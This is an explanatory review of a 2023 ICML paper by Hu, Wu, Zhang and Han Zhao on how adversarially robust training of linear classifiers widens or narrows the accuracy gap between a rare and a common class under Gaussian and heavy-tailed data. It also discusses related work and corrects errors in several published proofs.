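# Han Zhao and co-authors on adversarial robustness and the accuracy gap between classes

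## The question and how the paper sets it up

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small changes to its input to fool it. Classifiers rarely have this ability unless their developers train for it, and the training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The drop is uneven across classes, and a network can lose a few points of accuracy on one kind of object and more than twenty on another.

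In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) ask how adversarial robustness affects the accuracy gap between two classes when one is rarer than the other. They published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023. They prove that robustness widens the gap for Gaussian data, where each class forms a bell-shaped cloud around its own mean. For heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are much more common, the gap can stay the same or shrink.

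Yuzheng Hu, Fan Wu and Han Zhao of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign wrote the paper with Hongyang Zhang of the University of Waterloo. Zhao, the last-named author, came to Illinois as an assistant professor in 2021 and leads the Trustworthy Machine Learning Group there. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists an earlier paper, written with Chi, Tian and Gordon in 2021, on accuracy disparity in regression, the task of predicting a number instead of a class. Hu and his co-authors cite it for the term "accuracy disparity". Several of Zhao's other papers examine tradeoffs between desirable properties, among them "Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations" and "Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression".

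In 2025 Zhao won a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation, worth $600,000 and running to July 2030. Adams (2025), in *CS professor Han Zhao wins two NSF awards*, reports that Zhao described it as a project on how robust, fair and private today's machine-learning systems are. The project mostly does not continue the 2023 paper, despite the similar description. It concerns ways of correcting a model after training, and "robustness" in its plan refers to generalisation to new tasks and domains, not resistance to attackers.

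### Robustness and what it costs

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gets it wrong. The usual example is a photograph that an image classifier labels as the wrong animal after every pixel has been shifted by an amount too small to see. The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change the adversary may make. Much of the work on images uses ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

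Adversarial training is the most common defence. At every step, the training program finds altered inputs that fool the current network and adjusts the network to classify them correctly. The trained network's standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly however the adversary changes them within the radius. Robust accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy, because the adversary can leave an input unchanged.

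Either kind of average can hide poor accuracy on a rare class. If a bank receives 99 genuine card payments for every fraudulent one, a filter that approves every payment is right 99% of the time but catches no fraud.

### The evidence that prompted the question

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) prompted the question with *To be Robust or to be Fair*, in which they found accuracy gaps between classes even though none was rare. They adversarially trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally large classes. The network reached 93% standard and 67% robust accuracy on "automobile", but only 65% and 17% on "cat".

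Xu and colleagues also wrote that the problem does not exist in ordinarily trained networks, which is a bit strong. In their own figures, ordinary training already left 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of cars misclassified, a gap of 9.5 points. After adversarial training the error rates were 34.8% and 6.1%, and the gap had grown to almost 29 points. The error rate rose by far more points for cats than for cars, but it roughly tripled for both, so one could read the whole pattern as adversarial training multiplying the errors that were already there.

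Xu and colleagues raised this difficulty themselves, noting that the wider gap might be only a by-product of lower average accuracy. They answered with a small theoretical model in which two Gaussian classes have the same size, but one is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. The best robust linear classifier makes more mistakes on the wide class than the best standard one does, but fewer on the narrow class. A general increase in errors could not produce that result. The model shows that robustness can shift errors from one class to another, but not how much of the cat problem comes from such a shift.

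Philipp Benz and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020). They found gaps between classes across datasets, architectures and optimisers, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. They attributed part of the gaps to classes that look alike. When they reweighted the training loss to narrow the gaps, overall accuracy or robustness fell.

Ma, Wang and Liu took the next step, varying the training radius, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, presented in 2022. They trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 at radii from 4/255 to 16/255 and attacked each version with a quick one-step method at 16/255. As the training radius increased, average robust accuracy rose from 28.9% to 41.3%. It rose from 34.2% to 62.4% on ships but fell from 12.0% to 7.8% on cats, and the variance of robust accuracy across the ten classes tripled.

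Some of that growth in the spread between classes is arithmetic. Under a stronger, twenty-step attack, a ResNet18 trained at the smallest radius had an average robust accuracy of 3.5%, and ten classes with accuracies near zero cannot differ by much. The spread can grow as the average rises. The result for the cat class is harder to explain this way, because its accuracy fell while the average rose.

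The problem is now called "robust fairness", and many remedies have been proposed. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) treat it as established that adversarial training opens gaps between classes, and they cite training methods since 2022 that aim to close them. They object to reporting a single overall robustness score because it conceals which classes lack protection. They scored 22 published robust models class by class, using a guaranteed lower bound on the change an attacker needs. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and the more robust models tended to have wider gaps. The point about the floor applies to this last finding too, because a model that isn't robust on any class has no robustness gap.

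### What Hu and colleagues add

Much of this work compares robust accuracy between classes of equal size. Hu and colleagues instead make one class rarer and measure accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Hu and colleagues' model is also more general in some ways than the one in Xu and colleagues' paper, which fixes the means in a special pattern and allows only ℓ∞ attacks. Hu and colleagues allow any two means, any covariance matrix (the table of numbers that sets a cloud's width and tilt) and any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. But they require both classes to share the same covariance matrix, which rules out the difference in width that drove the earlier result, so neither model is a special case of the other.

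Earlier theory had already addressed class imbalance. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derived optimal robust classifiers for two and three Gaussian classes with arbitrary imbalance, and found that the conflict between standard and robust accuracy grows as the data become more imbalanced. Hu and colleagues instead study a trade-off between classes.

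The overlap with Ma and colleagues is greater than it first appears. Their model includes a parameter α, the share of inputs that belong to one of the two classes. When both clouds have the same width, their formulas for the two error rates differ only through a constant K, which they describe only as positive. Working out the optimum shows that K is proportional to log(α/(1−α)), which is zero when the classes are equally common. So in the equal-width case the entire gap they derive comes from class imbalance, although they do not present it that way. Hu and colleagues compare the two papers and mention the different measure of fairness and the narrower choice of parameters, but not the role of imbalance.

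In Theorem 5.7, Ma and colleagues claim that, for clouds of equal width and radii below certain limits, robust accuracy varies at least as much between classes for the robust classifier as for the standard one. Hu and colleagues sharply criticize the proof, objecting that a step is missing between two consecutive lines and that the final inequality is false when the radii are small.

The second objection is correct. The final line holds only if the product of two factors is at least 1. The first factor is the exponential of a negative number, so it is below 1. The second is (S/(S − 2ε))², where S is the sum of the two mean parameters and ε is the training radius. As ε shrinks to zero, the second factor approaches 1 while the exponential stays below 1, so the product is below 1 when ε is small enough.

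Hu and colleagues write that the errors "undermine the validity of their findings". This overstates the problem, because the theorem is true and a shorter argument proves it. With equal widths, the robust error rates of the rare and the common class are Φ(−a + m) and Φ(−a − m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a depends on the testing radius but not the training radius, and m is a positive constant divided by S − 2ε. Raising the training radius raises m, which increases the rare class's error rate and reduces the common class's, so the gap widens. A training radius of zero gives the standard classifier. Ma and colleagues rely on the same monotonic behaviour for their Theorem 5.5. The faulty proof remains in the conference proceedings.

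### The formal setup

The majority class is labeled −1 and the minority class +1. The imbalance ratio R is the probability of the majority class divided by the probability of the minority class. In the card-payment example, R = 99. The classifier is linear. It computes a score w·x + b from the input x, using a list of weights w and an intercept b, and outputs the score's sign, sgn(w·x + b).

For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix, considering only linear classifiers does not lower the best achievable accuracy in the standard case, because the best possible classifier is linear. For the robust case, Hu and colleagues rely on an analysis by Dobriban and colleagues that covers ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversaries.

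The standard loss is the probability of a mistake on an unaltered input:

standard loss = R/(R+1) · P(w·x + b ≥ 0 | y = −1) + 1/(R+1) · P(w·x + b ≤ 0 | y = +1)

The first probability is the error rate on the majority class and the second is the error rate on the minority class. Each is weighted by how common its class is. This is a 0-1 loss, in which every mistake counts equally, whether it is a missed fraud or a genuine payment stopped by accident.

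The robust loss is the probability that *some* change δ within the radius produces a mistake. There are infinitely many such changes, but the problem is simpler for a linear classifier because adding δ to any input changes the score by the same amount, w·δ. Hölder's inequality limits the size of w·δ to ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and ‖w‖_q is called the dual norm of w. The adversary can always choose a δ that reaches this limit.

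For example, let w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the adversary can move each coordinate by up to 0.1. Moving each by the full amount in the direction that hurts shifts the score by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. An ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line length of the change at 0.1, so the best move is along w and shifts the score by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

So an input survives every attack only if its score clears zero by more than ε‖w‖_q on the correct side:

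robust loss = R/(R+1) · P(w·x + b ≥ −ε‖w‖_q | y = −1) + 1/(R+1) · P(w·x + b ≤ ε‖w‖_q | y = +1)

The adversary may attack both classes. In the bank's case, that means making fraudulent payments look genuine and genuine payments look fraudulent, though few real fraudsters would bother with the second.

The standard classifier is the pair (w, b) that minimises the first loss, and the robust classifier minimises the second. Hu and colleagues assume unlimited data, so both classifiers minimise true probabilities rather than estimates from a sample. In practice a rare class suffers partly because it has few examples to learn from, but here the minority class is at a disadvantage only because it counts for less in the loss. The theory also doesn't depend on any training method, since it compares exact minimisers, which adversarial training can only approximate.

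Accuracy disparity is standard accuracy on the majority class minus standard accuracy on the minority class. The disparity gap is the robust classifier's accuracy disparity minus the standard classifier's, and the main theorems are about this gap.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 card payments are fraudulent. The standard filter clears 9,890 of the 9,900 genuine payments and catches 80 frauds, so its accuracy disparity is 99.9 − 80 = 19.9 points. The robust filter clears 9,895 genuine payments and catches 50 frauds, for a disparity of 49.9 points. The disparity gap is therefore 30 points, although overall accuracy falls only from 99.70% to 99.45%.

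Hu and colleagues measure both disparities on unaltered inputs, even though the robust classifier is trained to withstand attacks. This is a sensible choice because standard accuracy gives the comparison a meaningful baseline. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the ordinarily trained network had a robust error of 100% on every class, so its robust accuracy was equal across classes only because it was zero for all of them. Hu and colleagues leave out the separate question of whether the rare class is also easier to attack, known as robustness disparity.

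## Why robustness widens the gap when the data are Gaussian

A linear classifier gives each input a score and chooses a class from that score alone. When the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, their scores form two bell curves of equal width. The weights w determine how far apart the curves are, and the intercept b determines where the cut-off between them lies.

### The error rates

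In Theorem 3.1, Hu and colleagues give each class's error exactly. Let θ⁺ and θ⁻ be the means of the minority and majority class, and Σ their shared covariance matrix. The theorem uses two vectors, u and v, which solve

Σu = θ⁺ − θ⁻

Σv = θ⁺ − θ⁻ − 2ε ∂‖v‖_q

where ∂‖v‖_q is the gradient of the dual norm at v (or a subgradient, where the norm has a kink). The standard classifier's weights are proportional to u and the robust classifier's to v. Three distances then determine the errors, all measured in standard deviations of the score:

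- r = √(u·Σu) is the distance between the two curves under the standard classifier.
- s = √(v·Σv) is the distance under the robust classifier after the adversary has pushed every input as far as possible towards the other class.
- D = v·(θ⁺ − θ⁻)/s is the distance under the robust classifier when nobody has altered the inputs. Hu and colleagues write this fraction out and give it no symbol.

The errors on unaltered inputs are:

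| Classifier | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Φ(−r/2 + log R / r) | Φ(−r/2 − log R / r) |
| Robust | Φ(−D/2 + log R / s) | Φ(−D/2 − log R / s) |

When the classes are equally common, log R is zero, the best cut-off is halfway between the curves, and both classes have the same error. Otherwise, the cut-off moves towards the minority curve. At a distance t past the midpoint, the minority curve is e^(rt) times as high as the majority curve. The best cut-off is where that ratio equals R, so t = log R / r.

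For the robust classifier, the same argument gives log R / s, because the robust loss counts errors on attacked inputs, whose curves are only s apart. Standard accuracy depends on the unaltered inputs, whose curves are D apart. So the robust classifier has a cut-off suited to curves that overlap much more than the ones it is tested on.

Dobriban and colleagues had already derived the optimal robust classifier for this kind of data, and *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives a second proof that allows for imbalance. Hu and colleagues' contribution is to write out the robust classifier's errors for each class and compare them with the standard classifier's.

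### A change of direction and a loss of separation

Robustness usually changes the direction of the weights, because features that an adversary can easily overwhelm become less useful. This can only bring the unaltered curves closer together. Since Σu = θ⁺ − θ⁻, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

v·(θ⁺ − θ⁻) = v·Σu ≤ √(v·Σv) · √(u·Σu) = s·r

and dividing by s gives D ≤ r. The two are equal only if Σ^½u and Σ^½v point the same way. Theorem 3.3 follows at once. If the classes are equally common and the directions differ, robustness raises both errors from Φ(−r/2) to Φ(−D/2).

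The effect on the cut-off comes from s. Taking the dot product of v with its defining equation gives s² = v·(θ⁺ − θ⁻) − 2ε‖v‖_q, so s = D − 2ε‖v‖_q/s. So s is smaller than D, and therefore smaller than r. (Hu and colleagues instead prove s < r by showing that r² − s² is at least 4ε‖v‖_q.) When R is above 1, log R / s is then larger than log R / r, and the cut-off moves further into the minority class. Intuitively, when the curves overlap more, an input's position is weaker evidence of its class, so the best guess relies more on how common each class is.

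Hu and colleagues call this second effect a reduction of the classifier's norm. The name is a little misleading, since multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change any predictions. The length of v matters only because it determines the cut-off.

This effect occurs alone when the adversary is ℓ2 and the clouds are equally wide in every direction. The robust weights then point in the same direction as the standard ones, so D = r, while s = r − 2ε. Suppose a bank has R = 99 genuine payments for every fraud, and the curves are r = 4 standard deviations apart. The standard filter misses 20% of frauds and stops 0.08% of genuine payments. With ε = 0.85, s falls to 2.3, and the robust filter misses 50% of frauds and stops only 0.003% of genuine payments. If frauds and genuine payments were equally common, both filters would be wrong on 2.3% of each. Dobriban and colleagues had already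 shown that robustness to ℓ2 attacks does not reduce accuracy when classes of this kind are balanced.

### Theorem 3.6 and its missing condition

Theorem 3.6 combines the two effects. Whenever R > 1, the disparity gap is positive, so the robust classifier has the larger accuracy disparity.

The accuracy disparity is the minority error minus the majority error, which equals the area under a standard bell curve over an interval. For the standard classifier, the interval is centred at −r/2 and extends log R / r to either side. For the robust classifier, it is centred at −D/2, which is at least as close to the peak, and extends log R / s to either side, which is further. Moving the interval towards the peak can't reduce the area, and widening it must increase it, so the robust classifier has the larger disparity.

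The theorem also states that the gap grows with R as long as the robust classifier's minority error is at most 50%. Some limit like this is necessary because, as R grows without bound, both classifiers come to label everything as the majority class, both disparities approach 100 points, and the gap shrinks back to zero.

Hu and colleagues omit a condition that their proof needs, which is that ‖v‖_q is positive. When ε is at least half the distance between the means, measured in the adversary's norm, the adversary can make the two means coincide. Then v and s are both zero, and the robust formulas divide by zero. They impose a similar condition in their later section on heavy-tailed data. The omission matters little because, for such a large ε, the best robust classifier always predicts the majority class, so its disparity is 100 points and the gap is still positive.

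### The link to regularised regression

The equations for u and v have the same form as the conditions for the best fit in linear regression. Ordinary least squares chooses coefficients β that satisfy XᵀXβ = XᵀY, where X holds the inputs and Y the values to predict. Adding a penalty λ‖β‖_q for large coefficients subtracts Nλ ∂‖β‖_q from the right-hand side, where N is the number of examples. Replacing XᵀX with Σ, XᵀY with θ⁺ − θ⁻ and Nλ with 2ε gives the equation for v. A larger perturbation radius therefore acts like a heavier penalty, shrinking both the solution and s. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, q = 1 and the penalty is the one used in the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. The same happens to weak features in the example below.

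### A worked example

Hu and colleagues adapt an example that Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each input has 4 strong features, with mean 1 in the minority class and −1 in the majority class, and 48 weak features, with means 0.5 and −0.5. Every feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary may change each feature by up to 0.75, which is enough to reverse the sign of a weak feature's mean but not a strong one's. The majority class is R = e² ≈ 7.4 times as common as the minority class.

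The standard classifier uses all 52 features and has r = 8. The robust classifier gives the weak features zero weight, so D = 4, and the attack on the strong features leaves s = 1. The errors on unaltered inputs are:

| Classifier and imbalance | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, R = 1 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Robust, R = 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Standard, R = e² | 0.009% | 0.001% |
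| Robust, R = e² | 50% | 0.003% |

Discarding 48 useful features lowers accuracy by 2.3 points on each class when the classes are balanced. At an imbalance of about seven to one, it raises the minority error from Φ(−3.75) for the standard classifier to Φ(0), or 50%, for the robust one. The standard classifier would reach 50% minority error only if the majority class were about 80 trillion times as common as the minority.

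The majority's error also rises slightly in this example, from 0.001% to 0.003%. Hu and colleagues write that the loss of separation lowers the majority's error. That effect alone does lower it, as with the bank's filter, but here the change of direction raises it by more.

The numbers are extreme because Hu and colleagues chose a radius that leaves only an eighth of the original separation. A radius of ε = 0.6 would still eliminate the weak features, but s would be 1.6 and the minority error about 23%.

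### Is the trade-off inherent?

Hu and colleagues conclude from Theorem 3.6 that there is an "inherent trade-off" between adversarial robustness and equal accuracy. In their formulas, though, R enters only through each class's weight in the loss, which a developer can change. If both classes count equally in training, log R disappears, while v and the direction of the robust classifier stay the same. In the worked example, both standard errors become Φ(−2), or 2.3%, which removes the 50-point disparity. Hu and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it uses only their formulas.

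Weighting the classes equally raises the overall robust error, which depends on s instead of D. The original robust classifier fails under attack on Φ(1.5) = 93.3% of the minority and Φ(−2.5) = 0.6% of the majority, or 11.7% of the whole population. With equal weights, it fails on Φ(−0.5) = 30.9% of each class, and therefore of the whole population.

That increase in overall robust error matters less than it seems to, because a classifier that always predicted the majority would have a robust error of only 11.9%. The supposedly optimal robust classifier improves on that by 0.2 points, while getting almost all of the minority wrong under attack. If the two classes matter equally, the average of their robust errors is the better measure, and equal weighting reduces it from 47.0% to 30.9%.

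"Inherent" is therefore too strong a word for the disparity. Equal accuracy conflicts with overall robust accuracy on an imbalanced population, but this matters only to a developer who wants to maximise overall robust accuracy. "Inherent" better describes the accuracy that both classes lose when the direction changes, because no choice of class weights recovers it.

The idea of reweighting predates 2023. In *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (2021), which Hu and colleagues don't cite, Wang, Li and colleagues proved that for ordinary linear classifiers on Gaussian data, weighting the rare class by the imbalance ratio removes the logarithmic term from the intercept. They also tried reweighting on image networks, with less success. In one experiment they trained a network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 50 of horses. Adversarial training with equal weights per image gave a standard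 accuracy of about 100% on cats and 0% on horses. When each horse image counted 150 times as much as a cat image, both accuracies were about 60%. In ordinary training, increasing the weight on horses hardly affected accuracy on cats.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how poorly adversarially trained networks separate the classes, and Hu and colleagues' formulas are consistent with that explanation. In the worked example, equal weighting raises the majority's standard error from 0.003% to 2.3% for the robust classifier, but only from 0.001% to 0.003% for the standard one. The theory assumes unlimited data, so it can't explain everything in the experiment, where giving 50 horse photographs more weight doesn't add any new ones.

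### Training methods for imbalanced data

Several later methods counteract the same logarithmic term in deep networks. The simplest is the balanced softmax loss, which predates Hu and colleagues' paper. It adds the logarithm of each class's size to that class's score during training, but not at test time. With two classes, the added terms differ by log R, so the network no longer has to learn the preference for the common class itself.

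In *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) argue that this correction is not enough. Their theoretical model is a special case of Hu and colleagues' model, with equally informative features and an ℓ∞ adversary, though they don't cite the earlier paper. Their formulas for the rare class's standard error follow from Theorem 3.1, but they also derive its robust error and show that adversarial training makes the rare class *less* robust than ordinary training does. This result depends on the features being equally informative. In Hu and colleagues' example, which has weak features to discard, robust training cuts the common class's robust error from 84.1% to 0.6% and leaves the rare class's at 93.3%.

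In their remedy, Cho and colleagues first build a balanced subset of the data by repeating images from rare classes and dropping images from common ones. They adversarially train a "teacher" network on this subset. Then they train the final network on all the data with the balanced softmax loss, plus a term that encourages it to agree with the teacher.

They tested the new method on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 50 times as many images as the smallest. On the rarest class, plain adversarial training reached 12.7% standard and 1.0% robust accuracy, balanced softmax reached 63.2% and 22.0%, and the new method reached 73.8% and 36.9%. Their abstract reports a 20.3-point gain in robust accuracy on this class over earlier methods, but that figure is based on the networks at the end of training, when those trained with the older methods had deteriorated. When each network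 is measured at its best point, the gain over the strongest competing method is 3.8 points.

Another approach is to use a different perturbation radius for each class. Hyungyu Lee and colleagues proved in *DAFA* (2024) that, in a two-class model, training one class against larger perturbations than the other reduces the first class's standard error. The larger perturbations bring its training examples closer to the other class, so the cut-off moves away from the first class.

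Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, apply this to rare classes with their method, RobustLT. They prove that, for Gaussian classes, a suitable pair of radii makes the best intercept zero and the two error rates equal. In practice, they increase the radius with the square root of the logarithm of the imbalance. On CIFAR-10 with a 50-to-1 imbalance, their settings give the largest class a radius of about 5.6/255 and the smallest about 12.9/255. They don't cite Hu and colleagues either.

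Zhang and colleagues state in their Theorem 4.4 that some pair of radii always meets both their condition for robustness and their condition for balance, but no pair does in Hu and colleagues' example. The first condition requires both radii to lie between 0.5 and 1, while the second requires the majority class's radius to be below 0.5. Radii of 0 for the majority class and 1 for the minority class would still make the classifier drop the weak features and balance its errors, but it would then not train on any attacked examples from the majority class.

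The measured gains are also uneven. At an imbalance of 100 to 1, Zhang and colleagues report that RobustLT raised the standard accuracy of plain adversarial training from 40.5% to 42.1% and its robust accuracy from 10.9% to 13.7%, averaged over the eight rarest of the ten classes. When added to a method that already used balanced softmax, RobustLT raised robust accuracy from 26.4% to 32.3% but lowered standard accuracy from 70.6% to 68.9%.

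Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas together in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*. (The lead author is Mengnan Zhao, not Han Zhao, and the paper doesn't cite Hu and colleagues.) Their method combines a correction for class size similar to balanced softmax, RobustLT's class-specific radii, extra weight on classes that do badly under attack, and a penalty aimed at the pairs of classes the model most often confuses under attack. On CIFAR-10 with a 50-to-1 imbalance, it reached 62.4% standard and 27.1% robust accuracy on the eight rarest classes. Without the correction for class size, the figures fell to 45.6% and 20.5%. With only that correction and the radii, they were 58.8% and 22.3%. Most of the gain in standard accuracy therefore came from the part that counteracts the logarithmic term, as one would expect from the Gaussian theory.

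None of this rules out a drawback to the correction. Zhao and colleagues trained on imbalanced data but tested on equal numbers of images from every class, as Wang and colleagues had done. In Hu and colleagues' example, equal weighting would lower robust error from 47.0% to 30.9% on such a test, but raise it from 11.7% to 30.9% on a population as imbalanced as the training data.

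## What changes when the assumptions are relaxed

A bell curve drops very quickly away from its centre, so a score far enough on the minority's side is overwhelming evidence for the minority class, no matter how rare that class is. Hu and colleagues next consider data in which extreme values are common and such evidence is weaker.

### Stable distributions

Han Zhao and co-authors use the symmetric α-stable distributions, a family whose tail index α lies between 0 and 2, with lower values giving heavier tails. An index of 2 gives the Gaussian, and an index of 1 gives the Cauchy distribution, whose density is 1/(π(1 + x²)). About 6% of values from a standard Cauchy distribution lie more than 10 units from the centre, compared with practically none from a standard Gaussian. Most members of the family have no simple density formula, so mathematicians define them by their characteristic function,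 exp(iμt − |ct|^α), where μ is the centre and c the width. The variance is infinite when α is below 2, and a Cauchy distribution has no mean either, so they describe each class by its centre instead.

Hu and colleagues give two reasons for using stable distributions. First, a weighted sum of independent stable variables with the same α is also stable with that α. A linear classifier's score therefore has the same distributional shape as the features, and the error rates can be written with a single cumulative distribution function, Φ_α, in place of the Gaussian Φ. Second, varying α shows which conclusions depend on the data being Gaussian.

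If the features are independent and each has width 1, the score has width ‖w‖_α. Averaging 100 Gaussian features therefore divides the noise by 10, but averaging 100 Cauchy features leaves it unchanged.

### Balanced classes

The best cut-off is again halfway between the two centres. With the weights scaled so that ‖w‖_α = 1, both classes have the error Φ_α(−w·(θ⁺ − θ⁻)/2). The standard classifier maximises the separation w·(θ⁺ − θ⁻), while the robust classifier maximises the separation minus a penalty of 2ε‖w‖_q. The penalty can't increase the separation. By Theorem 4.3, when α > 1 and q lies strictly between 1 and infinity, the penalty reduces the separation, so both classes lose accuracy.

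Theorem 4.1 gives two exceptions. The first is when q = α, as with ℓ2 attacks on Gaussian data and ℓ∞ attacks on Cauchy data. The penalty is then the same for every choice of weights, so it has no effect. The second is when α is at least 1 and the classes differ by the same amount on every feature, so the attack does not favor weighting one feature more than another.

Theorem 4.3 omits a further exception, in which the classes differ by the same amount on some features and not at all on the rest. Both classifiers then give the uninformative features zero weight and have the same weights on the others. The proof's conclusion that all the weights must have equal size is wrong, because some can be zero.

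A more important limit is that Theorem 4.3 excludes q = 1, the value for ℓ∞ attacks. Hu and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold in this case too, but they prove it only for Gaussian data.

They also write that rescaling the features extends the results to features of unequal width. But rescaling distorts the set of changes the adversary can make, and the exception for q = α no longer holds. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the best weights against an ℓ2 adversary as a multiple of (Σ + τI)⁻¹(θ⁺ − θ⁻), where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the radius. If the informative features are independent but differ in width, raising τ changes the direction of the weights and lowers accuracy.

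### A rare class with Cauchy data

For imbalanced classes, Hu and colleagues analyse only the Cauchy case, with independent features of width 1 and an ℓ∞ adversary. D now stands for the largest difference between the two centres on any single feature. They assume ε is less than D/2, so the adversary can't close this gap.

Since averaging doesn't reduce Cauchy noise, both classifiers can put all their weight on the feature where the classes differ most. Only the cut-off can differ. Put the majority's centre at 0 and the minority's at D. As before, the best standard cut-off t is where the minority's curve is R times as high as the majority's:

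1 + t² = R(1 + (t − D)²)

t = (RD − √(RD² − (R − 1)²)) / (R − 1)

The attack moves the centres to ε and D − ε. The robust cut-off is therefore ε plus the same formula with D − 2ε in place of D.

Theorem 4.5 covers severe imbalance, where R is at least 2 + 4D². The number under the square root is then negative for both classifiers, so no such cut-off exists. The ratio of heights between two Gaussian curves grows without limit, but between two Cauchy curves it never exceeds D² + 2. If the majority class outnumbers the minority by more than that ratio, no value of the feature is strong enough evidence for the minority. Both classifiers then always predict the majority, and the disparity gap is zero because both disparities are 100 points.

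The theorem's bound is loose. The formula shows that R ≥ 2 + D² is enough for classifiers to stop predicting the minority class, and they stop at even smaller imbalances. At D = 4, the theorem requires an imbalance of 66, but the standard classifier stops predicting the minority at about 7.4. A linear classifier must assign every point beyond its cut-off to the minority, including points in the far tail, where the majority is again more common.

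When the classes are far enough apart, robustness raises the majority's error and lowers the minority's, which narrows the disparity (Theorem 4.7). This holds if both best cut-offs are finite and D² > (R + 1)²/(R(1 − κ)²), where κ is a number below 1 such that ε ≤ κD/2. With the smallest possible κ, the inequality becomes D − 2ε > (R + 1)/√R.

The narrowing happens because a Cauchy curve's height far from its centre falls with the square of the distance. The cut-off is therefore roughly √R times as far from the majority's centre as from the minority's. When R = 4, it is about two-thirds of the way from the majority's centre to the minority's. If an attack brings the centres closer, the cut-off moves back towards the midpoint in proportion, which helps the minority. In the Gaussian case, the cut-off moves away from the midpoint.

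Hu and colleagues give no numerical examples of these theorems. The disparities below are not from their paper but come from a separate calculation with the formulas above:

| R | D | ε | Standard disparity | Robust disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 4.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4.8 points | 100 points |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 12.2 points | 100 points |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 11.5 points | 14.0 points |

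Theorem 4.7 applies to the top row, where robustness lowers the minority's error from 9.5% to 8.7% and raises the majority's from 4.7% to 4.9%. Neither theorem applies to the other three rows, where robustness widens the disparity.

With R = 4, the best classifier assigns every input to the majority class once the distance between the class centres after the attack falls below about 2.28. When D = 10, the robust disparity therefore falls to about 2 points as ε rises towards 3.86, then jumps to 100. When D = 4, the jump comes at ε = 0.86. In the bottom row, neither classifier assigns everything to the majority, and robustness widens the disparity moderately, much as it does with Gaussian data.

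Hu and colleagues introduce their heavy-tail results by writing that the increase in disparity "disappears", which is true under the conditions of their two theorems but not for Cauchy data in general. Theorem 4.7 also requires finite cut-offs, which rules out some cases that its distance condition allows. At R = 10, the distance condition allows attacked centres as little as 3.5 apart, but the best classifier never predicts the minority class when they are less than about 5.2 apart.

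### Errors in the appendix proof

The proof of Theorem 4.7 contains sign errors. In equation (8) of the appendix, Hu and colleagues give the standard classifier's minority error as Φ₁((−D − √Δ₁)/(R − 1)), where Δ₁ = RD² − (R − 1)². Substituting the cut-off t into the minority error Φ₁(t − D) shows that the −D should be +D. At R = 4 and D = 10, the printed formula gives a minority error of 3.2%, below the majority's 4.7%, but the corrected value is 9.5%. The formula for the robust classifier in equation (9) has the same sign error.

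The proof then defines d(ε) = (R + 1)ε + √Δ₂, where Δ₂ is Δ₁ with D − 2ε in place of D. A larger d means a higher majority error and a lower minority error, so proving the theorem requires d(ε) > d(0). The text instead claims that d is decreasing and that d(ε) < d(0), which would prove the opposite of the theorem.

The derivative in the proof is correct, however. It is positive exactly when the attacked distance exceeds (R + 1)/√R, which the theorem's condition guarantees, so Theorem 4.7 is true as stated. Theorem 4.5 is also true as stated, although its proof uses the false inequality (R − 1)²/R ≥ R + 2. The right-hand side should be R − 2, which is enough for the proof.

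### Classes with different spreads

The Gaussian theorem also requires both classes to have the same covariance matrix. Hu and colleagues suggest that future work study different covariance matrices and how they interact with imbalance. A one-feature example that is not in their paper shows how much a difference in covariance could matter.

Suppose the majority class is twice as common as the minority, their Gaussian distributions have standard deviations of 2 and 1, and their centres are 6 apart. The best standard cut-off is two-thirds of the way from the majority's centre to the minority's, and both classes have an error of 2.3%. With ε = 1.5, the robust cut-off is closer to the majority. The majority's error rises to 4.0% and the minority's falls to 0.6%, which changes the disparity from zero to −3.4 points. If the minority has the wider distribution instead, the disparity rises from 3.0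 to 8.6 points. Whether robustness harms the minority can therefore depend on which class is more varied, even when the data are Gaussian.

Differences in spread can also create class gaps without any imbalance, as Xu and colleagues showed for adversarial training. Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, study the same cause in ordinary training. For a linear classifier with weights w and no intercept, and class centres at θ and −θ, the error on class y is Φ(−w·θ/√(w·Σ_y w)). The numerator is the same for both classes, so the whole gap comes from the difference between their covariance matrices Σ_y. They also derive exact limits for the errors when the weights come from a finite sample and the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of features. Increasing one class's variance raised the error on both classes, but more on that class.

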